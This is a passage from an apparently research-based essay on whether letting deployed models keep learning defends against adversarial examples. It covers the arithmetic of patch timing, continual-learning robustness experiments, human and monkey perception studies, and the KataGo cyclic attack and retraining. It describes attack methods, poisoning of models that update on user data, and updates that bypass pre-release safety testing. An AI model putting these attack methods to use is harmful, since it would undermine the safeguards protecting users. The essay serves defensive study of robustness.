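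Other researchers have built defences that regularly replace the model, called moving target defences. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) uses a pool of models and replaces the pool after a set number of queries. A weaker scheme picks one of a few fixed models at random for each input. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that with only three to six models, an attacker may find one input that fools them all. Even new models may share the old ones' weaknesses, as Nakkiran found with networks trained separately on the same data.

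Goodfellow is fairly confident that a successful defence requires the model to change during deployment, but he doubts that this is sufficient. He expects several parts to work only in combination, so adding one might bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place. The other parts he suggests are refusing uncertain inputs, asking people to label suspicious ones, and limiting how many queries each user can send. Refusal matters because an accurate model's decision boundary has to stay close to the correct one, which leaves little room for unpredictability near that boundary.

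### How quickly a patch has to arrive

Goodfellow compares models that never correct a mistake with a defence that blocks it immediately. Most updates would fall somewhere in between, and the following extension of his arithmetic, which is not in his article, covers those cases. Suppose an attacker uses each mistake $k$ times before the defender patches it, and then has to find another. Finding it takes $1/r$ queries on average, the last of which is the first use of the mistake. The attacker then repeats it $k-1$ times. Over many such rounds, the share of wrong answers is

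$$\frac{k}{1/r + k - 1}$$

| Uses of each mistake before the patch ($k$) | Error rate 0.1% | Error rate 2% | Error rate 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 26% |
| 10 | 1% | 17% | 78% |
| 50 | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

At an error rate of 2%, patching after a single use keeps the error share at 2%, while patching after 50 uses lets it rise to about 51%. As long as $k$ is much smaller than $1/r$, the share is roughly $kr$, so halving the error rate helps about as much as patching after half as many uses. The last column corresponds to the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, if the attacker perturbs each image using the best known methods but can't check beforehand which attempts will succeed. An attacker who can check submits only the attempts that will succeed, so $r$ is effectively 1 and the error share is 100% however quickly the patches arrive.

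The calculation assumes that patches leave $r$ unchanged. If learning from one mistake also corrects related ones, $r$ falls with each round, and continual learning does more than shorten the time each attack works. If the update makes the network forget something it knew, $r$ rises. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to start a new search after each patch. That isn't true if the patch covers only one exact image, because a slightly altered image will probably work just as well.

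### The comparison with Go players

A popular argument for letting a deployed model keep learning comes from the board game Go. In 2023, a strong amateur repeatedly beat two of the best Go programs by using a trick that another program had discovered. A professional who lost this way would remember the trick or hear about it from other players, and would not lose to it again. On this view, the programs' real defect is that they cannot learn from their defeats.

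People seem to have two advantages in the calculation above. They may respond after only one or two losses, which keeps $k$ small. They can also work out what they misunderstood, so the correction extends to similar positions and lowers $r$. Today's networks usually need many examples to change their behaviour reliably, so just letting them keep learning might not provide either advantage.

The main reply is that the attacking program could train against a frozen copy of its opponent for as many games as needed, while nobody can replay a human millions of times with their memory reset after each game. If a program could replay the same afternoon against one professional over and over, it might find a type of position in which that player makes the same oversight every time, or it might not. Since nobody can run this experiment, our failure to find such tricks against professionals is weak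 evidence that they don't exist.

If adversarial examples for humans exist, people are vulnerable to some at every moment, but are protected because attackers cannot search for them efficiently and each one soon stops working. This would support Goodfellow's case for dynamic models, but not the claim that a learning system has fewer weaknesses to begin with. People also learn less reliably from being fooled than the Go argument implies. Many optical illusions still work on people who know exactly how they work, and some victims of fraud fall for the same kind of scheme again.

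The comparison also can't show what learning contributes, because a human brain differs from a Go program in much more than its ability to keep learning. A more direct test is to retrain a Go program on the attack and then attack it again, as researchers have since done.

### Reducing errors instead

Gilmer and colleagues instead conclude from the test-set attack, in which an attacker waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake, that defenders should reduce the number of ordinary mistakes. They point out that many defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on clean images, which makes the defended models more vulnerable to this attack. They recommend that researchers also measure errors on images altered by noise, shifts, rotations and other changes that the model did not see in training.

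Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but states his disagreement in it. He thinks the total volume of errors in the input space matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces a single point for each image, so the points it can reach have zero volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify almost all of them.

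The experiments on two spheres support Goodfellow here. Gilmer and colleagues note that a gradient attack reliably found errors even when the network misclassified fewer than one random point in 100 million. Someone sending random points would need more than 100 million attempts on average to find an error. A lower error rate therefore protects well against an attacker who waits for ordinary mistakes, but much less against one who can search for them by optimisation.

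But simple attacks can find mistakes faster than a defender could patch them one at a time. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits and tested them on Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, at the time the best-defended one on MNIST. They needed a median of six queries to find an error. If each patch fixed only one image, an attacker using this method would usually find another mistake quickly, so a useful update would have to teach the network to ignore such lines in general.

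Gilmer and colleagues do see a role for updating models in reactive defences, which adapt to attacks already in use. They praise a spam filter whose designers had noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling words and built the filter to cope with it. But an attacker who uses the model's current weights to compute an attack can recompute it after each update. Continual learning therefore looks most useful against attackers who are slow to adapt or who know little about the current model.

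Some protection can also come from outside the model. A social-media site can ban an account after its first attempt to upload forbidden images, and a voice assistant can announce each command it receives. Both measures make it harder for attackers to search for the model's mistakes, and neither changes its weights. A fair test of continual learning should therefore compare a model that keeps learning with a frozen model that has such protections.

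### When the attacker becomes a teacher

Even Goodfellow's memorisation defence lets attackers influence how it treats later inputs. Someone who knows a bank is about to email its customers could submit the same message to the spam filter first, and the filter would then block the real copies. An attacker can do more harm to a model that updates its weights. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a safe model could drift into unsafe behaviour if malicious users poison its data or new learning accidentally erases its safety training.

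To learn from a mistake, the system also has to detect it and get the correct answer. Goodfellow suggests asking for labels when the model detects suspicious activity. Those labels have to come from someone the attacker can't influence, which rules out relying on ordinary user feedback. The most damaging mistakes may produce no feedback, because someone who gets a forbidden image past a filter has no reason to report it.

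Faster updates can limit repeated attacks, but they leave less time for safety checks. At an error rate of 2%, the formula above allows only about five uses of each mistake if the error share is to stay below 10%. If a person took an hour to review new training examples, the attacker could use a mistake 36,000 times at ten queries a second before the model was updated. Automatic updates could respond within five uses, but nobody would have checked what the model was learning. A developer could avoid part of this conflict by blocking suspicious inputs immediately and training on them only after review.

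### Losing the model that people tested

If a model is frozen, the version in use is the one people tested before release. Goodfellow accepts that this would no longer be true under his proposal. He writes that training updates "are not very reliable and can often ruin the model", and that nobody can yet verify in advance that a training method will keep producing good updates indefinitely. He regards the separation between training and deployment as useful, but believes defending against repeated attacks requires ending it.

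In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan extends this concern to large AI models in general. Before a major release, developers run fixed benchmarks, have testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publish the results in a document called a model card. Those results may not hold once the model changes, and current evaluations cost too much to repeat after every update. In Chan's hypothetical example, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

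Repeating the tests could also make them less informative, because a model may adapt to the tests themselves if the results feed back into training, even indirectly. Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests has a similar problem. Chan notes in the abstract of the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many of these methods assume a single static base model. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, adds that the usual procedure makes one pass over a fixed set of human preferences and must be rerun to take in later changes.

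Testing the current version more thoroughly would not solve this. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test based only on a model's inputs and outputs can guarantee its behaviour after even one training update. In robotics, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that updates can damage safe behaviour without anyone noticing until a failure occurs, and that a robot has too many possible inputs for developers to retest them all.

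Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, reply that freezing a model is not a safe alternative. They argue this for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. The system's surroundings change after deployment, partly because of what it does, so a frozen system either gets worse or needs people to intervene. They recommend that developers keep testing after release and have a fallback system ready.

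Supporters of continued learning give two commercial examples. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles more than 400 million requests a day, repeated its cycle of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours. Its learning system showed users 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from completed matches. Lyft first tested it by alternating between the old and new systems, and reported more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

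These examples show that companies can benefit from updating models frequently. But neither result concerns deliberate attacks, and both systems have a built-in measure of success. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that receive a reliable reward signal, which an attacker may take away. Their claim that the world changes is also less relevant to image recognition, since a photograph of a cat remains a photograph of a cat. The attacker's behaviour does change, though, so their argument applies if the defender can observe that behaviour reliably.

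Another reply is to restrict the updates so that developers can prove something about them beforehand. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ of possible weights around the current ones in which every setting meets a chosen standard:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

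Here $\phi$ could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that $\delta$ is the highest acceptable error rate on the original task. The model then trains in any way the developer likes. If an update takes the weights outside $T$, the method moves them back to a nearby point inside it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data, so it holds even if an attacker chose all of them. (Because the method checks the standard on a finite sample, it can still fail with some small probability.)

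The guarantee covers only the behaviour that $\phi$ measures. In the experiments, $\phi$ measured accuracy on ordinary examples, so a model could stay inside the region and still become easier to attack. The method also greatly limits how much the network can change. It sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight and calculates how far the outputs could move, but these estimates become looser in deeper networks, and the early layers can end up almost frozen. On CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the final layer of ResNet18 after the first task. If the fragile features arise in earlier layers, such updates would leave them in place.

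*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies a similar method to reinforcement learning. It points out that standard ways of preventing forgetting, such as penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, do not formally guarantee safety.

Developers can also limit the damage without a proof. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes "assurance renewal", which means deciding whether the safety claims made for a system still apply after it changes. The new version first runs alongside the old one or in a small part of the service, and gains full authority only if it performs well. Chan suggests monitoring a deployed model with classifiers that need little compute, and testing whether certain relationships still hold after an update. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. She notes that nobody has yet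 applied these methods to continual learning, and that they are probably not enough. They also take time, which again gives an attacker longer to reuse a mistake.

### What each explanation predicts

The arguments so far mostly concern how long a mistake lasts. Whether a model that keeps learning makes fewer mistakes in the first place depends on what causes them. The predictions in this table are inferences from the explanations in the previous sections, and proponents of those explanations may not have made or endorsed them. The middle columns assume a network of fixed size that keeps training for ordinary accuracy on data similar to its original training data.

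| Explanation | Would there be fewer adversarial examples at a given moment? | What would patching one attack achieve? | What would help more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dimension and a nearly linear response | No, because many small changes still add up | It would correct one region and leave other directions open | Adversarial training, or on sphere-like data a drastic fall in the error rate |
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | No, because those features still predict the labels | The same feature would still work on other images | Updates that make the feature useless for prediction |
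| Fitting wrong labels (Nakkiran) | No, and there would be more if user feedback contained errors | It could remove a flaw specific to the old weights | Clean labels, or stopping before the network fits the errors |
| Too few examples (Schmidt and colleagues) | Possibly, if the stream supplied much more varied data | Very little, since one example adds little information | Large amounts of new data, combined with adversarial training |
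| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis) | No, and there could be more if new features had to share the same dimensions | It could rearrange some overlaps and create others | A larger network, or one that drops features it doesn't need |
| Too few parameters (Bubeck and Sellke) | No, and the best possible smoothness would fall as the network fitted more examples | Very little, because the shortage would remain | Parameters that grow in number with the data |
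| Gradient training (Vardi and colleagues) | No, because the same method favours fragile solutions | The shared perturbation would hardly change | A different training objective or method |

The two explanations based on capacity lead to the most pessimistic predictions. With a fixed number of parameters, fitting four times as much data doubles the smallest Lipschitz constant possible under Bubeck and Sellke's law. If superposition is the main cause, a network that keeps learning new features without dropping old ones should become easier to attack. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If so, an updated network that kept its old arrangement of features would remain vulnerable to old attacks.

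Only the explanation that models train on too few examples predicts that learning from a stream of ordinary data would improve robustness, and even then the result depends on how the model trains on that data. Under most of the other explanations, the result depends mainly on whether the updates include adversarial training. A developer could do adversarial training before release and then freeze the model, so an experiment has to separate the effect of adversarial training from the effect of continuing to learn.

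The explanations can't settle how large any of these effects would be. Experiments can measure them by asking the following questions:

- If two networks of the same design see the same data, one in a continuing sequence and the other in a single training run, which has the higher robust accuracy?
- After a model learns from one successful attack, how many queries or how much computing time does the attacker need to find another?
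- Does a model that adjusts itself to each input still resist attacks designed with full knowledge of the adjustment?
- How much of the training stream does an attacker have to control before the updates do more harm than good?
- When language models and agents learn from their users, do they correct their mistakes without losing the safe behaviour that developers tested?

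## Whether learning continually gives a network, or a brain, fewer adversarial examples

Most studies that combine continual learning with robustness examine how to keep a defended network robust while it learns new tasks. A few also report results for undefended networks that learn tasks in sequence, which is a fairer test of whether continual learning itself makes networks more robust. At the standard perturbation budget, these networks are about as easy to fool as ordinary ones.

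### Sequential training without a defence

The experiments imitate a changing stream of data by splitting a dataset into tasks. Split-CIFAR10, for example, divides CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs, and the network finishes training on one pair before it sees the next. In a task-incremental test, the experimenter tells the network which pair includes the image's class. In a class-incremental test, the network has to choose among all ten classes.

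Researchers also have to compute their attacks against the version of the model they are testing. Attacks computed against an earlier version would only measure how well they transfer to the updated one, and could make it look more robust than it is. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), which studies a classifier that sees each training example only once, always computes its test attacks against the final weights.

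In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) compared sequential training on Split-CIFAR10 with ordinary training on all ten classes together. They used ResNet18 throughout and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Most of their sequential learners use replay, storing either 200 or 5,120 of the 50,000 training images. One of them, DER++, also stores the scores the network originally gave those images. The table gives the class-incremental results, with and without adversarial training.

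| Training | Clean accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 91.81% | 0.00% | 79.33% | 50.93% |
| In sequence, nothing stored | 19.66% | 5.17% | 19.34% | 15.65% |
| In sequence, 200 images stored | 48.80% | 0.27% | 28.18% | 17.86% |
| In sequence, 5,120 images stored | 83.34% | 0.08% | 61.88% | 27.28% |
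| In sequence, DER++ with 5,120 images | 85.74% | 1.51% | 68.67% | 26.95% |

Among the sequential learners without a defence, only the one that stored nothing had noticeable robust accuracy, and it was also the worst classifier. Its clean accuracy was just under 20%, which is what a network would score if it recognised only the last two of the ten classes. It had probably become a two-class classifier, which leaves an attacker fewer wrong classes to push it towards. Even so, its robust accuracy on the earlier pairs of classes fell by an average of 33 points as it learned later ones. In the task-incremental test, the same kind of network scored 4.44% under attack, although guessing between two classes would score 50%.

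*Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with another method, iCaRL, which stores 2,000 images and trains the new network to imitate the old one's answers on old classes. After five stages of training on CIFAR-10, the network had 67.17% clean accuracy, but 1.00% under PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 58.31%, 0.53% and 0.00%. The paper does not include an undefended network trained on all the classes together for comparison, but such a network could hardly have been less robust.

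When perturbations can be as large as 8/255, almost every undefended network scores close to zero, so these experiments can't distinguish a network that breaks at 1/255 from one that breaks at 4/255. The results rule out a large benefit from continual learning, but they could miss a small one, such as a doubling of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

One experiment with a smaller budget is harder to interpret. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) trained an undefended network on forty tasks of five classes each, taken from a reduced version of ImageNet, and told it which task each image came from. With a budget of 2/255, the network kept about 46% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64% on clean images. But they did not train an ordinary network on the same classes for comparison, and choosing among five classes is easier than choosing among two hundred.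 When they tested the same type of network on a similar dataset without telling it the task, its accuracy was about 2% under attack and about 13% on clean images.

### How much robustness later updates erase

A network that has been made robust can lose this robustness while learning something else. Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, measured the loss over sequences of ten tasks. In Permuted MNIST, every task uses the same handwritten digits but scrambles the pixels in a different fixed order. In Split-CIFAR100, each task has ten new classes. They trained the networks with a defence called input gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty for large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels:

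$$L(f_\theta(x),y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\|$$

They combined this with several methods for preventing forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. GEM stores old examples and adjusts any update that would increase the loss on them. GPM allows only updates perpendicular to the main directions of the network's activations on old data. The last row of the table is Ru and colleagues' own method, DGP. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. The brackets give the average change, in percentage points, on earlier tasks since the network first learned them.

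| Method | Permuted MNIST, clean | Permuted MNIST, robust | Split-CIFAR100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 36.8% (−66) | 14.1% (−75) | 10.3% (−45) |
| EWC | 84.9% (−12) | 39.4% (−47) | 12.6% (−43) |
| GEM | 96.4% (−1) | 12.1% (−73) | 21.2% (−33) |
| GPM | 97.2% (−1) | 70.4% (−11) | 34.4% (−13) |
| DGP | 97.6% (−1) | 81.6% (−1) | 36.6% (−12) |

The averages include the last task, which the network has had no time to forget. If robust accuracy on that task is the same as it was on the others when they were new, the unprotected network's robust accuracy on the earlier tasks fell from about 82% to 7% on Permuted MNIST and from about 51% to 6% on Split-CIFAR100.

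GEM's result is the most worrying for anyone updating a deployed model. The model trained with GEM lost only one point of clean accuracy on the old digits, but its robust accuracy fell from about 78% to 5%. A developer who tested the updated model only on ordinary images would miss this loss of robustness.

The attacks were also weaker than usual, with budgets of 20/255 on MNIST and 2/255 on Split-CIFAR100. Ru and colleagues chose these budgets because every method, including their own, lost much of its robustness to standard-strength attacks after two or three new tasks.

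### Why robustness fades faster than accuracy

Accuracy on an old image depends on the network's output for that image. Robustness also depends on the gradient of that output with respect to the input, as in the linear explanation. An update can leave the output unchanged and still make this gradient much larger.

A linear classifier with two inputs shows how learning a new task can make an old image easier to attack without changing its score. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" when its score is positive, its weights are (1, 0), and an old image is the point (1, 0), which scores 1. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can lower the score only to 0.9. Learning a new task then changes the weights to (1, 10). The old image still scores 1, because its second input is zero, but the same attacker can now lower the score by 0.1 through the first input and by 1 through the second. The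 score falls to −0.1 and the answer changes.

Replay gives the network some old images to train on, but too few to preserve its robustness. In Mi and colleagues' experiment with 5,120 stored images, the adversarially trained network had 78% of the clean accuracy of the network trained on all classes together, but only 54% of that network's robust accuracy. This result fits Schmidt and colleagues' theory that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, since replay leaves only a small sample of each old class.

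Adversarial training can also make a network forget faster. With 200 stored images, it reduced clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18%. Mi and colleagues trace this to the way a classifier learns from its mistakes. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score $z_c$ of any wrong class $c$ equals the probability $p_c$ that the network gives to that class:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c$$

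Training pushes an old class's score down in proportion to the probability the network gives that class. Suppose the network is learning about trucks and gives a clean truck image a 5% probability of being a cat, an old class. If an attack raises that probability to 60%, training on the attacked image pushes the cat score down twelve times as hard. Over thousands of new images, this teaches the network to stop answering "cat". Adversarial examples made from stored cat images push the cat score up and reduce forgetting, but there are too few of them to compensate.

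Mi and colleagues propose a second cause, which they call gradient obfuscation. A network that overfits its few stored images computes attack directions that suit those images, so it learns less about the old classes in general from the adversarial examples it trains on. They found that its gradients differed greatly in direction from those of a robust network trained on all classes together. This is weak evidence alone, because any two separately trained networks would differ somewhat. The difference also shrank as the network stored more images, which is stronger evidence.

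For the first problem, they subtract more from the scores of old classes than from those of new ones during training, which weakens the push against old classes. For the second, they avoid storing images on which PGD fools the network at most of its steps, because these lie close to the current decision boundary. The supplement to the 2025 conference version of *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* tests the selection rule alone, with 200 stored images. The rule raised robust accuracy from about 51% to 60% when the network was given the task. It made no difference in the harder class-incremental test, where robust accuracy stayed just under 16%, so the push against old classes seems to be the larger problem there.

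With both changes, the robust accuracy of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, rose from 18.05% to 30.42% in the class-incremental test. Robustness still declined, but by an average of 48 points instead of 68.

Testing with a weak attack can underestimate the loss of robustness. When Bai and colleagues added adversarial training to their sequential learner on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 36.83% under PGD but only 16.71% under AutoAttack. A gap of a few points is common for adversarially trained networks, but a gap of 20 suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples. They then also trained the network on nearly equal blends of old and new images that it had recently misclassified under attack. This raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 19.74%, still well below what adversarial training achieves when all the data is available at once.

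### Protecting the old network from the updates

Ru and colleagues' method follows directly from the distinction between a network's output and its slope. Let $X^l$ be the old data as it enters layer $l$, and $\Delta W^l$ the change in that layer's weights. They aim for updates that satisfy two conditions:

$$X^l\,\Delta W^l = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l = 0$$

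The first condition, taken from GPM, keeps the outputs for old images the same. The second also keeps the gradients of those outputs the same. In the first layer, the second condition rules out any update, because the layer's input is the image itself, whose derivative with respect to itself is the identity matrix. Ru and colleagues therefore gave each task its own first layer, so using the system requires knowing which task an image belongs to.

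To save computation, the method also constrains only the sum of the gradients over all pixels, so individual gradients can still change. Under AutoAttack, it scored 11 points higher than GPM on Permuted MNIST but only 2 points higher on Split-CIFAR100. As the number of tasks grows, the two conditions rule out more directions, making it harder for the network to learn anything new.

Krukowski and colleagues separate the tasks more completely. Their system, SHIELD, uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task has a short learned vector, which the hypernetwork turns into a classifier for that task. When a new task arrives, training penalizes changes to the classifiers that the hypernetwork produces from the old vectors.

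They make each classifier robust with interval bound propagation. Instead of a single image, this method passes a box containing every image within the budget through the network. If the box entering a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ has centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$, the box leaving it has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The method ends with a lower and an upper bound on every class score. If the lower bound for the correct class exceeds the upper bound for every other class, no attack within the budget can change the answer. Training on the worst case inside the box makes more images pass this test.

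When given the task, SHIELD reached 63.08% accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 2/255, while Ru and colleagues' method reached 36.6%. On a sequence of ten ImageNet tasks with five classes each, SHIELD reached 57.9% and Ru's method 32.1%. Different architectures may explain part of the advantage, but the supplement to *SHIELD* reports that a version with 5.6 million parameters, close to the 5.5 million in Ru's network, reached 54.55% on Split-CIFAR100.

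Separate classifiers contribute much of this. When Krukowski and colleagues kept the interval training but replaced the hypernetwork with EWC, clean accuracy on Split-CIFAR100 fell from 67.45% to 15.97%. SHIELD stays robust on old tasks mainly by leaving their classifiers almost unchanged.

SHIELD works much less well without a label saying which task an image belongs to. It then runs the classifiers for all the tasks and uses the most confident one. Robust accuracy dropped to 15.17% on Split-CIFAR100 and 12.66% on the ImageNet tasks. Clean accuracy fell to 23.11% and 19.16%, so most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong classifier, which happens even without an attack. A deployed model rarely gets such a label, so these lower figures are probably more realistic.

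Krukowski and colleagues also claim, as a theorem, that an update preserves the guarantee for an old image if it changes no class score for that image by more than $M/2$. Here $M$ is the certified margin, the lower bound for the correct class minus the highest upper bound among the others. But this condition limits the change only at the clean image, while the guarantee covers the whole box around it. The two-input classifier above is a counterexample, if "not cat" has a fixed score of zero. Its margin was 0.9 before the update and its clean score did not change, yet an attack within the box succeeded afterwards. A correct condition would have to limit how far the bounds move. The measured accuracy under attack doesn't depend on the theorem, but developers should recompute the bounds after each update.

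Robustness may also help continual learning, the reverse of the usual claim. *The Importance of Robust Features in Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Khan, Bouaynaya and Rasool, 2023) built a dataset of robust features, based on the same idea as the filtered images of Ilyas and colleagues. Four continual learners forgot less when trained on this dataset than on the ordinary data. Mi found that adversarial training speeds up forgetting, but that procedure differs from training on filtered images, which never include an attacked truck that the network mistakes for a cat. Training on filtered images therefore avoids the strong push against old classes.

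### Training on video-like experience

Splitting a dataset into tasks poorly reflects how animals learn. An infant sees the same cup from slightly different angles for several seconds, and sees cups again the next day. Seeing objects continuously could teach a visual system that small changes in an image rarely change the object, which is close to what robustness requires.

Kong and Norcia (2021) tested this idea in *Are models trained on temporally-continuous data streams more adversarially robust?* They compared networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks pretrained on frames from SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras that infants wore over a long period. They attacked both kinds of network as the networks sorted labelled SAYCam frames into 26 categories. The networks pretrained on the infants' videos were more robust.

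The comparison does not isolate the effect of continuity, because SAYCam also differs from ImageNet in its objects, lighting and camera quality. The test frames also came from the same source as one group's pretraining data, and a network may be harder to fool on images like those it was pretrained on. Training two networks on the same frames, one in their original order and one in shuffled order, would isolate the effect.

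A developer could train a network on video and then freeze its weights, so even a clear benefit from continuous input would not show that a model has to keep learning after deployment.

### What experiments on monkeys and people can show

The argument from biology is that people learn throughout life and don't mistake a slightly altered image of a cat for guacamole. But nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so experiments on animals and people have to use perturbations computed on artificial networks, which may not transfer to brains.

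Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this with monkeys in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They used an artificial network in place of the brain to compute image perturbations meant to change the responses of neurons in the visual system, then recorded from the neurons while the monkeys viewed the perturbed images. The neurons were about as sensitive to small perturbations as the units of adversarially trained networks.

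The neurons could be more fragile than the experiment found, because the artificial network only approximates the brain and a different perturbation might have had a larger effect. But a monkey uses many neurons to identify an object. If the changes in different neurons partly cancel when later brain areas combine them, the animal's judgement could be more stable than the individual responses.

The comparison with adversarially trained networks matters most for the argument about learning, because those networks were frozen when the researchers tested them, while the monkeys had been learning since birth. If both are similarly sensitive to small perturbations, a system can reach this level of robustness without learning after deployment. Ordinary networks are much more fragile than either, but the monkeys' advantage over them could come from evolution, brain structure or years of visual experience.

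Adversarial perturbations can also shift human judgements. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) built perturbations against an ensemble of networks with an added processing step that imitates the human eye. Participants saw each image for less than a tenth of a second and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations made them more likely to choose the attacker's class. Perturbations flipped upside down before being added had less effect, so the result wasn't simply due to poorer image quality. The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and many of the changes were visible on closer inspection.

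Participants in that study had no time to move their eyes, which could have made them unusually easy to fool. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two perturbed versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. People chose the version perturbed towards "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255.

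The same perturbations affect people much less than they affect networks. A preference slightly above 50% in a forced comparison doesn't mean that people see a cat, whereas an undefended network will often give the wrong label with high confidence. The effect on people persists even when they can look for as long as they like, so eye movements don't remove it completely. People also share some of the networks' sensitivities, which is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' theory if some of the fragile patterns are real features of the images.

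Neither human experiment gave the attacker anything like white-box access. The perturbations came from networks trained on labelled photographs, so they could exploit only the weaknesses that people share with those networks. Someone with a detailed model of one person's visual system might do much better. The large gap between human and machine error rates therefore reflects differences in both robustness and the attacker's access, which these experiments can't separate.

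These studies provide even less evidence about continual learning, because none of them varied how much the subjects could learn. They measured how people and neurons respond to the perturbations in front of them, whereas learning from a mistake, as in the argument about Go players, can only help with later images. To test learning, an experimenter could show two groups of people many perturbed pairs and, after each choice, tell only one group which way the perturbation was meant to push them. If that group became less biased on new pictures with newly computed perturbations, continued learning would have reduced a weakness in human vision. If it improved only on pictures it had already seen, people would have learned only to correct individual mistakes.

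## Whether retraining on each attack stops the next one

Researchers have already run a similar test on machines by training a system on an attack that beat it, then letting the attacker train again against the updated system. The most detailed results come from the board game Go, where conditions favour the defender because the best programs play far better than any person and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go attacks are not small perturbations, but they fit Goodfellow's wider definition of an adversarial example.

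### The cyclic attack on KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when this research began, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are good and who will win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly how many positions the search examines before each move, and KataGo plays better with more visits.

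Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it:

1. The attacking program plays many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
2. When it plans ahead, it runs KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It needs no access to the weights or gradients.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo, or one that searches more.

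In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program first builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

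The attacking program won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, which is well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo can take more than an hour per move. Yet the attacking program loses to amateurs, because it has little skill at Go apart from this trick. A Go expert on Wang's team learned the trick from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

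Wang's team found the cyclic attack only after patching an earlier one, which made KataGo pass too soon and lose on points. Training the earlier attacker took 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They trained a new attacker against the patched program for 2,223 GPU-days, and it learned the cyclic attack. The two training times are not directly comparable, since the passing attack works only when KataGo searches very little or not at all. The patch eliminated the passing attack completely because a simple rule could cover every case. Nobody has written such a rule for rings of stones, so KataGo has to learn to recognise them from examples.

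### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as players reported other versions of the attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

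Wang's team then resumed training their attacker against the retrained program. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues did the same with two later versions. The table shows the cyclic attacker trained against each version.

| KataGo version | Further training for the attacker | Attacker's win rate, 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate, more search |
|---|---|---|---|
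| June 2022, before the retraining | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 GPU-days | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
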